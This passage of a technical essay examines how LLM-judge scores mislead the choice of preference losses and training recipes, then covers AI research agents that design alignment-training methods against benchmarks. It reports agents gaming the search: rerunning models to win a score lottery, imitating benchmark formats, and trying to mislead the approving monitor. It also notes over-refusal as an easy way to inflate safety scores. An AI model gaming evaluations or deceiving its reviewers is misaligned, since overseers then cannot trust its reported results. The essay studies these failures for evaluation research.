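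This removes the amplification, but the judge still reduces the real gain from 2.05 to 1.88 because its scores partly hide the differences the team is looking for. The loss is much worse in a late round. With $\sigma_Q = 0.3$ and the same correlation, the real gain is only 0.06, and if $c$ were below −0.6, the winner would on average be worse than a method chosen at random. A positive correlation instead exaggerates real differences, so the team chooses better but also overstates its gain more.

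The formula also assumes 100 independent draws. Variants of one method resemble each other, so the best of 100 variants stands out less than the best of 100 unrelated methods. The formula assumes a bell curve too, which real improvements may not follow. Hu and Tang found that a few rewrites were disastrous, while large improvements were rare. To test a version of this selection model, they chose the best instruction of each round on one part of their data and checked its lead on another. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the lead held up, depending on the setting. Across all settings and test sizes, predictions of this share were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points when they assumed a bell curve and 3.4 when they used the actual distribution of effects.

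The normal assumption matters most if a few methods have enormous biases, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's constructed case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the highest scores can correspond to lower quality.

For example, suppose one method in a hundred finds an exploit that adds 5 units to its score from this judge, and the other figures are the same as in the first row. A search over 10 methods has about a 10% chance of including such a method, and a search over 100 has about a 63% chance. If one is included, it usually wins, because the best of the other methods scores only about 3. Here, unlike in the normal model, trying more methods makes the team much more likely to adopt one with little real advantage.

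### Types of Goodhart effect

The selection model describes regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define with nearly the same equation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They consider it unavoidable because choosing by any inexact measure also selects for that measure's errors.

The method with the 5-unit exploit is closer to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches a region where the measure relates differently to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underestimates wind speeds beyond those it was designed for. They distinguish this from approximate rules that people learn from ordinary observations and that fail at the extremes. A judge can fail in both ways. It may have learned that headings usually go with good answers, which stops being true when a method puts headings everywhere. It may also misjudge text unlike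 anything in its training.

These two types require only selection, while causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in what produces the score. For example, if the proposer in a method search finds that long answers score well and writes a loss that rewards length, length no longer indicates quality as it did before.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent's behavior undermines the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. Training a model on a judge's score is similar because the reward changes the model's behavior, which then undermines the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that adversarial effects were not expected in its 2022 experiments because the models weren't capable enough, and cautions that its curves might not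 hold for models that were. The Llama model whose non-answers fooled several judges in Liu and colleagues' study is at least close to this case, though nothing shows that it planned to deceive.

A search that trains on human preferences and uses the judge only for the final ranking therefore faces mainly regressional and extremal effects. The other two also arise if the search uses the judge as the reward or gives the judge's detailed scores to the proposer.

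### Good agreement, poor choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge whose scores correlate reasonably well with trusted ones can also choose well among several answers. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and four answers to each prompt from versions of Llama. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the data included a reference score for each.

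GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes a judge's ability to recognize which prompts get better answers with its ability to tell apart answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Within a prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. On these figures, a judge that matched GPT-5 at recognizing which prompts get better answers, but could not compare answers to the same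 prompt, would still have an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Ties made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. Landesberg shows that with normal distributions and no ties, the share of the possible improvement a judge achieves equals its within-prompt correlation. Here that share would have been 27%. In the selection model, the same rule applies to choosing methods. In the first row of the table, the correlation between score and quality is 0.82, and the real gain of 2.05 is 82% of the 2.51 that perfect selection would bring.

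Easy cases can make a judge look better without improving its decisions. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set of four, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its share of the possible improvement rose to 67.2%, but it was no better at choosing among the original answers. In a smaller test of 500 prompts, five other judges achieved between 18.6% and 69.4% of the possible improvement, and each had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

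In one test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare answers directly raised the share achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared all four answers to each of 100 prompts in pairs, the share fell from 26.2% to 12.3%.

Choosing a training method is a different task from judging single answers, as Landesberg points out for comparisons of whole models. Averaging over many prompts removes most of a judge's random errors but not its bias toward a method. Depending on the size of that bias, a judge can rank methods much better than its agreement on single answers suggests, or just as badly.

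Both outcomes occur in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026). Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems. The pairs also came from Chatbot Arena, where a user had already voted for one answer in each. All five judges agreed poorly with individual votes, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.05 and 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the correlation between a judge's ranking of the nine systems and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

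The direction of each judge's bias explains much of this. The voters ranked Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Flash-Lite favored Google and OpenAI more than the voters did, and Anthropic less, so its bias mostly exaggerated differences the voters already saw. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did on a 0-to-1 scale, and scored Google's and OpenAI's lower. Its bias was therefore negatively related to quality, which hides real differences from a search.

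More grading did not solve the problem. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems. With 25 verdicts per pair, Flash-Lite reliably reproduced that preference in 22 of them. Luna failed to do so in 16, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance. The votes also record what users liked rather than verified quality, and the systems were finished products from different companies, whose styles may differ more than those of models that one team trains with slightly different losses.

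## Choosing a loss function or training recipe by a judge's score

In 2024, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent loss functions for preference data and used GPT-4's grades to decide which were good. They then tested the best losses on other tasks and published the scores, so we can compare the search's ranking with those results.

### The search

GPT-4 was instructed to give its reasoning, a name for the next loss and the code. The instructions included some known losses with their scores, such as 7.888 for the DPO loss and 7.881 for the hinge loss. If the code passed a quick test, a training run applied the loss to a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on example conversations. Each run took about half an hour on eight GPUs. Every run used the same preference pairs and the settings of an existing DPO recipe, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05.

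The trained model then answered the questions in MT-Bench, which *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) describes as 80 dialogues with 160 questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, and the average went back to the proposer as the loss's "fitness".

Lu and colleagues published the log of one run, in which GPT-4 proposed 18 loss functions. Four failed the code test, and the other 14 produced models that scored between 6.43 and 7.94. Only one loss, PADLL, beat DPO. It is essentially the DPO loss with half as much weight on pairs where the model has moved toward the rejected answer. When a mix of the DPO and hinge losses scored 7.738, GPT-4 incorrectly wrote that it had slightly outperformed DPO, and then proposed a variation on the mix.

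After about 100 losses in all, Lu and colleagues listed seven that had beaten DPO.

### The search winner on a second benchmark

AlpacaEval 2.0 has about 800 single-turn questions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the model's answer and a reference answer, which in this study came from either GPT-4 or the starting model. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning a statistical adjustment removes the estimated effect of answer length.

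| Loss | Search score (MT-Bench) | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 11.41% | 54.40% |
| AQL | 7.953 | 13.63% | 60.94% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.89% | 64.14% |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 15.55% | 64.41% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 12.26% | 57.48% |
| LRML (later named DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 14.78% | 65.18% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 10.67% | 56.14% |
| DPO | 7.888 | 12.81% | 63.34% |
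| DPO, model published by Hugging Face | 7.810 | 14.73% | 59.88% |

DBAQL won the search, but it had the second-lowest win rate against GPT-4 of the 11 models tested, which also included models trained with the hinge loss and a loss called KTO. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between search scores and win rates against GPT-4 is only 0.06. The correlation would probably be higher over all 100 losses, because the seven on the list had very similar search scores.

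Noise could easily have put DBAQL first. The models in the last two rows of the table were trained with the same loss, yet their search scores differ by 0.078. The seven new losses differ from one another by no more than that. DBAQL led DPO by 0.090, or about 14 points in total over 160 answers. If two runs of the same loss typically differ by 0.078, the best of 100 losses that are all as good as DPO would lead DPO by about 0.14 by chance. This estimate is weak because it relies on one pair of models, whose scores may differ for reasons other than chance. But *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) also describes MT-Bench as poor at separating training methods, because it has few questions and scores each answer on its own.

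DBAQL's poor result on AlpacaEval is harder to attribute to chance. Against GPT-4, it trails DPO by 1.4 points, less than the gap between the two DPO models. But against the starting model, it trails the two DPO models by 8.9 and 5.5 points, with standard errors below half a point. Those errors account only for the choice of questions, so an unlucky training run could still explain the result.

A difference between the tasks could also explain the reversal. MT-Bench includes follow-up questions and many math and coding problems, and a loss that helps with these may not help with single requests.

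Judge bias is a third possible explanation for the reversal, but it would have to affect the two tests differently. Both used a version of GPT-4 as the judge, so a bias that applied equally in both would have favored the same losses each time. The bias could have been stronger in one test because GPT-4 graded answers one at a time in MT-Bench and compared them in pairs in AlpacaEval. The length adjustment did not cause the reversal, since DBAQL's win rate against GPT-4 is lower than DPO's even without it (10.68% versus 11.23%).

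The published results can't separate these explanations. That would take several training runs per loss, plus grades from people or from an unrelated judge.

### DiscoPOP

Lu and colleagues recommended LRML, which they named DiscoPOP, although it ranked sixth of the seven losses in the search. They chose it because it did consistently well on the held-out tasks, so its scores on those tasks are probably somewhat inflated. In the paper's main comparison, the win rate against GPT-4 without length adjustment rises from 11.23% for DPO to 13.21% for DiscoPOP. With the adjustment, DiscoPOP's 14.78% is almost the same as the 14.73% of the DPO model from Hugging Face.

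DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

$$(1-s)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}) + s\,e^{-\beta\rho}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\rho/0.05}}$$

$\rho$ measures how far the model has shifted toward the preferred answer. At the start, $\rho$ is zero and both parts have equal weight. The weight shifts toward the exponential part as $\rho$ rises and toward the DPO part as it falls.

With $\beta = 0.05$, the blended loss is 0.85 at $\rho = 0$, falls to 0.79 at $\rho = -2.4$ and rises to 0.88 at $\rho = 1.4$. It drops below 0.79 again only when $\rho$ is near 5. At the start of training, where $\rho = 0$, the slope therefore pushes the model slightly toward the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip may catch pairs with unreliable labels. In a dataset of film reviews, 1.35% of the pairs ended up between the dip and the peak, and the two answers in those pairs were much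 closer in sentiment than usual. The paper also compares four losses on held-out preference pairs. DiscoPOP was the worst of them at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one, although its search score was higher than DPO's.

The shape also causes failures at settings the search never tried. With $\beta = 0.01$, the peak moves to a $\rho$ of about 7. In an experiment meant to teach a model to write positive film reviews, training with DiscoPOP got stuck at this setting, and the model wrote mostly negative ones. At $\beta = 2.5$ and above, training collapsed. Judge bias did not cause this problem, because even a perfect judge would have scored only models trained at $\beta = 0.05$.

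The best evidence for DiscoPOP comes from the same experiment. At moderate values of $\beta$, between 0.025 and 0.1, the DiscoPOP models scored slightly higher than the DPO models while staying closer to the starting model. A sentiment classifier, not GPT-4, scored the reviews. The classifier would not have GPT-4's biases about formatting or tone, so the gain is unlikely to come from exploiting them. However, the task was narrow, and the model was GPT-2, which is small and old.

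GPT-4 also judged summaries of Reddit posts, and on that task DiscoPOP roughly matched DPO. Against summaries that people had preferred, DiscoPOP had a length-controlled win rate of 81.9% and DPO had 82.8%. AQFL, which had the highest win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, had only 76.2%. The ranking of the losses evidently depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Searches since 2024

Lu and colleagues also ran their loop on image classification, scoring each loss by accuracy on held-out images. All the losses they report from this search beat the standard one, and the best three still worked on other networks and in training runs 20 times as long. A loop like this can therefore find methods that transfer when its score is a verified result.

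Several later searches use such scores. *AutoPref* (2026) has a language model write preference losses for systems that solve combinatorial problems. A candidate's score depends on how far its solutions fall short of the best possible ones, and the winning loss is frozen before it is tested on problems of other sizes. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tries each code change on several related training tasks, so a change that was lucky on one is less likely to survive. With equal computing power, its search for better ways to train language models found a relative accuracy gain of 2.48%, versus 0.92% for a search directly on the final task. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) extends the search from losses to whole reinforcement learning algorithms.

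*EvoRank* (2026), which describes a search for ranking systems, recommends measuring the evaluation's noise before starting, then checking by hand that at least one candidate has an effect larger than the noise, and basing the final decision on a held-out test. In the DiscoPOP search, measuring the noise would have shown that differences of less than a tenth of a point on MT-Bench mean very little.

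### Judge scores and measured abilities

The DiscoPOP study had no independent measure of how good its chat models were. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judge scores with results on tests that have known answers. They used Arena-Hard, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, to score models made from Llama-3-8B with different data and losses. They also built SOS-Bench, which combines about 152,000 questions from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety.

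Each model below was first trained on one of three collections of example conversations. Some were then trained further with DPO, always on the same preference data.

| Training recipe | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
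| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

DPO raised the judge's score in all three cases and more than doubled it in two. Knowledge scores fell by 1 to 2 points each time. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. Safety scores rose by 5 points with Magpie and by less than 1 point with the other two. Win rates and test accuracies are on different scales, so their changes can't be compared directly, but a team that looked only at the judge's score would have missed the drop in knowledge.

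The choice among the three data collections is a clearer example of method selection. With or without DPO, the judge strongly favors Magpie, but Tulu does better than Magpie on tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. A team that chose its data by the judge's score would have ended up with a model that was worse in all three areas.

Whether the judge was wrong depends on what the team means by quality. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with people's votes in Chatbot Arena, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two large collections of tests with known answers. The judge may therefore have been rewarding something that users like and the tests don't measure.

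Feuer and colleagues argue that judges' overall verdicts mostly reflect style. They asked judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately, and to give an overall score. Averaged over four judges, a model's style score had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This alone does not prove that style determined the verdict, because the same judge gave all the scores and a good overall impression could have raised the style rating (a halo effect).

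Their experiment with altered answers is more convincing. Changing one important fact in each of the best model's answers reduced the model's score by 13%, while condensing the answers reduced it by 63% and rewriting them sarcastically reduced it by 96%. The changes were not equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and condensing may remove useful detail. Still, 13% is a small penalty for getting an important fact wrong in every answer. The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o mini, and a stronger judge might catch more of the errors.

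Newer work partly supports the finding that judge scores and measured abilities can favor different methods. Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models with DPO and with a new loss, MMPO, in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. They used several values of $\beta$ and up to five passes through the data, and measured win rates with two judges and accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. For a model with 360 million parameters, the DPO setting with the highest win rate (71.8%) had an accuracy of 35.0%, while the most accurate DPO setting (36.6%) had a win rate of only 57.1%. The choice of loss also depended on the measure. When each loss used the setting with its best win rate, DPO had the higher win rate (71.8% against 67.5%), but MMPO was more accurate (36.5% against 35.0%).

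The conflict was weaker with an 8-billion-parameter model. The best DPO setting for win rate and the best one for accuracy had win rates of 64.5% and 64.0%. Choosing by the judges' scores would have raised the win rate by half a point and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

### The same losses under different judges

Researchers who propose a new preference loss usually compare it with older ones by judge win rate. They often compare DPO with SimPO, a loss that doesn't use the starting model's probabilities. In one setting of *RePO* (2025), SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 72.4% to 70.4% with length control and loses by 65.0% to 66.9% without it. In *AlphaPO* (2025), SimPO leads on length-controlled AlpacaEval with a Llama 3 model but trails slightly on Arena-Hard, by 32.8% to 34.1%, a gap well within the margin of error.

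A change of judge can have a much larger effect. OpenAI had retired the judge that earlier studies used for Arena-Hard, so Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, had GPT-4.1 judge the models that the SimPO researchers had released. The starting model, which had learned only from example conversations, scored 26.4%. All eight models with further preference training scored lower, including SimPO at 20.1% and DPO at 16.3%. In *RePO*, by contrast, every preference loss beat the starting model on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

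The UltraChat rows in Feuer and colleagues' table use the same data and loss, and there DPO raised the old judge's score from 9.2 to 13.8. GPT-4.1 scored the starting model about 17 points higher than the old judge did, but the DPO model only about 2.5 points higher. A team using the old judge would therefore adopt DPO, while a team using GPT-4.1 would reject it, a reversal that uniformly more lenient scoring can't explain. The results don't show which judge is closer to true quality. Qu and colleagues concluded that scores from the two judges may not be comparable, and used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for their main results.

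Some recent papers add a test that needs no judge. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) uses GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 both as the judge and as the source of the baseline answers, but it also tests models on writing database queries, which a program can check.

Differences in tuning can also look like differences between losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Most of the advantages over DPO reported in earlier papers disappeared. Introducing and tuning $\beta$ raised the win rate of one loss, ASFT, on Reddit summaries by 43 points, while the eight tuned losses all finished within 6 points of one another. The DiscoPOP search used settings from a DPO recipe for every loss, so some of the losses it rejected may only have needed different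 settings.

One difference remained after tuning. Some losses, including DPO and SimPO, depend only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, while others separately raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four losses of the first type scored 19.0 to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four of the second type scored 13.5 to 17.3%. The first type also did as well or better on mathematics problems with known answers, so the judge's preference probably reflects a real advantage.

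## AI agents that develop training methods against scored benchmarks

In the searches described so far, a language model proposed a loss function and a fixed program did the rest. AI agents can now do most of the research themselves. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, design training methods, write the code and revise their ideas based on the scores. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for correcting ten alignment failures, such as deceiving users or obeying instructions hidden in a document. In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave similar agents the single open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

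Language-model judges supplied only some of the scores in the study of ten failures, so its results mix the effects of judge bias with those of other benchmark flaws.

### How the agents search

Four agents first write a survey of earlier methods. Five other agents start from that survey and work on one failure in parallel, sharing a leaderboard of everything tried. For each new method, an agent writes a short paper describing the idea before it sees any result. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the code and blocks methods that use benchmark data or text from a larger model. An approved method gets about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the target model, a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result. The search stops after 48 hours, or earlier if scores level off.

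Each failure has three to five benchmarks. On each one, the evaluator calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The search score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 62% but a geometric mean of 34%, and a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline scores zero. Exploiting a flaw in one benchmark's scorer is therefore not enough to win, but a method could still benefit from a bias that all the scorers share.

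The table gives the best search score for each failure from the version of the study titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

| Failure | What the target model does wrong | Gap closed by best method |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
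| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
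| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |

A method also has to preserve the target model's general abilities. The evaluator tests these with 300 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with instructions that a program can verify. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

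With so few questions, this check catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and several winning methods came close to that limit. The winning methods for all ten failures made instruction following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the one for reward hacking lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but can't show that they are unchanged. Losses that the check can't detect don't count against a method, so a search can select a method that causes them if it gets a higher score.

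### Which scorers are language models

Simple programs score all three ability tests. Some safety benchmarks apply a fixed rule, some have a language model grade free text, and some grade the transcript of a longer interaction. Chen and colleagues don't list which benchmark uses which kind of scorer, but their descriptions identify a few. One hallucination benchmark uses a fine-tuned model to detect unsupported claims. HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, came with its own fine-tuned judge, which Chen and colleagues replaced with a stronger commercial model after checking that it reproduced the original grades. They don't name the commercial model, so it is unclear whether it belongs to the same family as the agents.

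The behavioral audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and converses with the target model while trying to provoke the bad behavior. A judge model then rates the worst thing the target did, from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it came from the same family as the agents that designed the training methods.

The ban on text from larger models removes the most obvious source of family bias, because the agents could not train a target on Claude's answers. In the preference leakage experiment, students benefited from their own teacher's judging because they had been trained on its answers. About three quarters of the agents' methods trained the target model on its own outputs instead. A subtler bias is still possible, because an agent may favor the same kinds of answers as a judge from its family and may design its training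 data accordingly. Chen and colleagues report no regrading of the audits by people or by another company's model, which would have tested for this.

The researchers validated each benchmark by hand before using it, inspecting about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the reference labels were accurate, that the benchmark provoked the intended behavior, and that it differed from the other benchmarks for the same failure. This kind of check finds gross errors but can miss smaller ones. If a scorer misjudges 5% of responses, there is more than a one-in-four chance that a sample of 25 will contain none of its mistakes. The inspection also came before the search, so it could not cover the kinds of answers that the winning methods later taught the models to give.

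### Evidence that the gains are real

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, in files that the operating system prevented them from reading. The hidden benchmark had to test the same kind of misbehavior in a new setting. For example, the agents working on deception optimized three parts of a benchmark called MASK, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench.

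For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no real effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen in about one in a thousand studies. The result is free of selection bias because the leaderboard ranked methods only by their search scores. For later tests, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark, and those methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

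How much this reveals about scorer bias depends on how much the hidden test differed from the benchmarks the agents optimized. For power seeking, the hidden test used unseen games from one of those benchmarks. For privacy, it used the part of one on European data protection law. A flaw in how those benchmarks assign scores could raise both the search score and the hidden score. DeceptionBench and the hidden tests for several other failures came from separate sources, so a shared flaw is less likely there.

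The Petri audits, which Chen and colleagues did not use to select methods in the main experiments, provide a second check. The chosen methods made the target models safer for almost every failure and conversation length. For two failures, the team also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each (lower scores are safer).

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
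|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard brought a large improvement in an audit with new scenarios and a different rubric. The improvement should have been small if the agents had mostly been exploiting their scorers, so this is good evidence against runaway bias, at least for these two failures.

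The gains nearly stopped above the median method. In the audit, the small difference between the winning deception method and the median method was well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may have been unable to guide further improvement, that such small models may have reached their limit, or that improvement continues but too slowly to detect with four audited methods. The winner's curse could also contribute. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for a team deciding how long to search.

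### Optimizing one benchmark

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to optimize. On prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was scored on. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model slightly worse on a third (−11.9%).

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimizing for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. They then tested each team's winning method on three refusal benchmarks that the team had not optimized for. For all three teams, the average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

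This can happen without a biased judge, because even a perfectly accurate judge of one narrow set of attacks would reward a method that stops only those attacks. In the jailbreak experiment, refusing more requests of every kind was an easier way to score well, and a separate check rejected methods that did this. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%, and on StrongREJECT the figures were 95% and 43%. The model produced by the most extreme method complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A team without the over-refusal check would have adopted methods like the rejected ones and reported much better results.

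The main experiments avoided such failures by requiring gains on several benchmarks at once. This helps guard against the quirks of any one scorer, but how much it helps depends on how different the scorers are. Three benchmarks graded by the same judge would protect less than three with unrelated scoring rules.

### Lucky scores and repeated submissions

Each winning score is the highest of roughly 150, and the benchmarks average about 200 examples. A score near 50% on 200 examples has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or 7% of the gap if the untrained model also scores near 50%. With three such benchmarks, the error in the search score is about 4 points, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 11 points above their average by chance. The real figure is probably lower, because all the methods are tested on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. Luck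 on this scale can't explain the 82% for deception, but it could explain a substantial part of the 26% for sycophancy.

The agents' access to scores also complicates the study's comparison with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for training ideas, gave them up to eight hours per idea, and ran each idea with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents had many attempts and got feedback after each one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

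Some agents deliberately tried to exploit the noise in the scores. After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read every transcript in chunks and rated how suspicious each one was, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged cases in full. They identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent wrote that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move." In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approves proposals. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

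The agent is right about the lottery under the leaderboard's rules. If a leaderboard keeps the best score, another attempt can raise a method's position but never lower it. Averaging all the scores for a resubmitted model would remove the incentive to rerun it, because a rerun would then be as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Averaging would not stop an agent from submitting many slight variations on one recipe, which has much the same effect without breaking any rule. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique. Scoring the finalists on new questions, as Hu and Tang did with rewritten instructions, removes this kind of inflation, whether or not it is intentional.

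The count of 39 includes only the cheating that two Claude models detected. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that every model they tested as a monitor missed some of the reward hacks in research agents' transcripts.

### When the audit becomes the search score

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used Petri itself as the search score. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, and its target was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could create training data but not change the training method. It had to address all ten failures at once. Additional checks rejected any dataset that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

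In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the audits in the main experiments, which used Petri as an independent test of methods chosen on other scores. The 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the same audit the agent was trying to improve. Luck and judge bias could both have raised it, and there is no hidden benchmark to measure by how much. The released model presumably was not selected using this audit, so the true gap is probably wider than seven points.

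If Sonnet 4.6 was again the auditor and judge, every model involved was a version of Claude. An independent judge would be especially valuable here, because a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect the agent's choice of data, the target's behavior and the final grade.

Two longer searches on open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, show that optimizing against Petri can produce models that refuse too many harmless requests. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and each audit covered 548 conversations and ten kinds of harm. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused too often, and the best submission that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the over-refusal check. On Qwen2.5-72B, 12 rejected submissions outscored the winner, and all 12 refused too often.

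The over-refusal check worked, but both searches ended at or just below its limit. The check rejects a model if the lower end of the model's 95% interval for over-refusal is above a limit set by the untrained model. For the smaller model, the winner's lower end was 1.024, equal to the limit. For the larger one, it was 1.004, just below the limit of 1.005. Both winners' average ratings were above the limit, so both probably refuse slightly more than the models they started from. In the main experiments, the winners also used much of the permitted loss in instruction following.

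The audit judge also rated over-refusal, using the same conversations it scored for safety, so this check will miss any kind of unhelpful answer the judge fails to recognize. Another check didn't use a judge. Petri rates a model that produces gibberish as safe because the model does nothing harmful. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues had a program flag responses with fewer than three words or too much repetition.

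### Deterministic checks above the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) argues that programs of this kind should make the final decision. It is a field report on systems that improve their own prompts for tasks such as reviewing contracts and rating code. A language model acting as the optimizer rewrites the prompt, and the system keeps the new version if its score doesn't fall. No model's weights change, so the system searches over prompts rather than training methods, but the selection step is similar.

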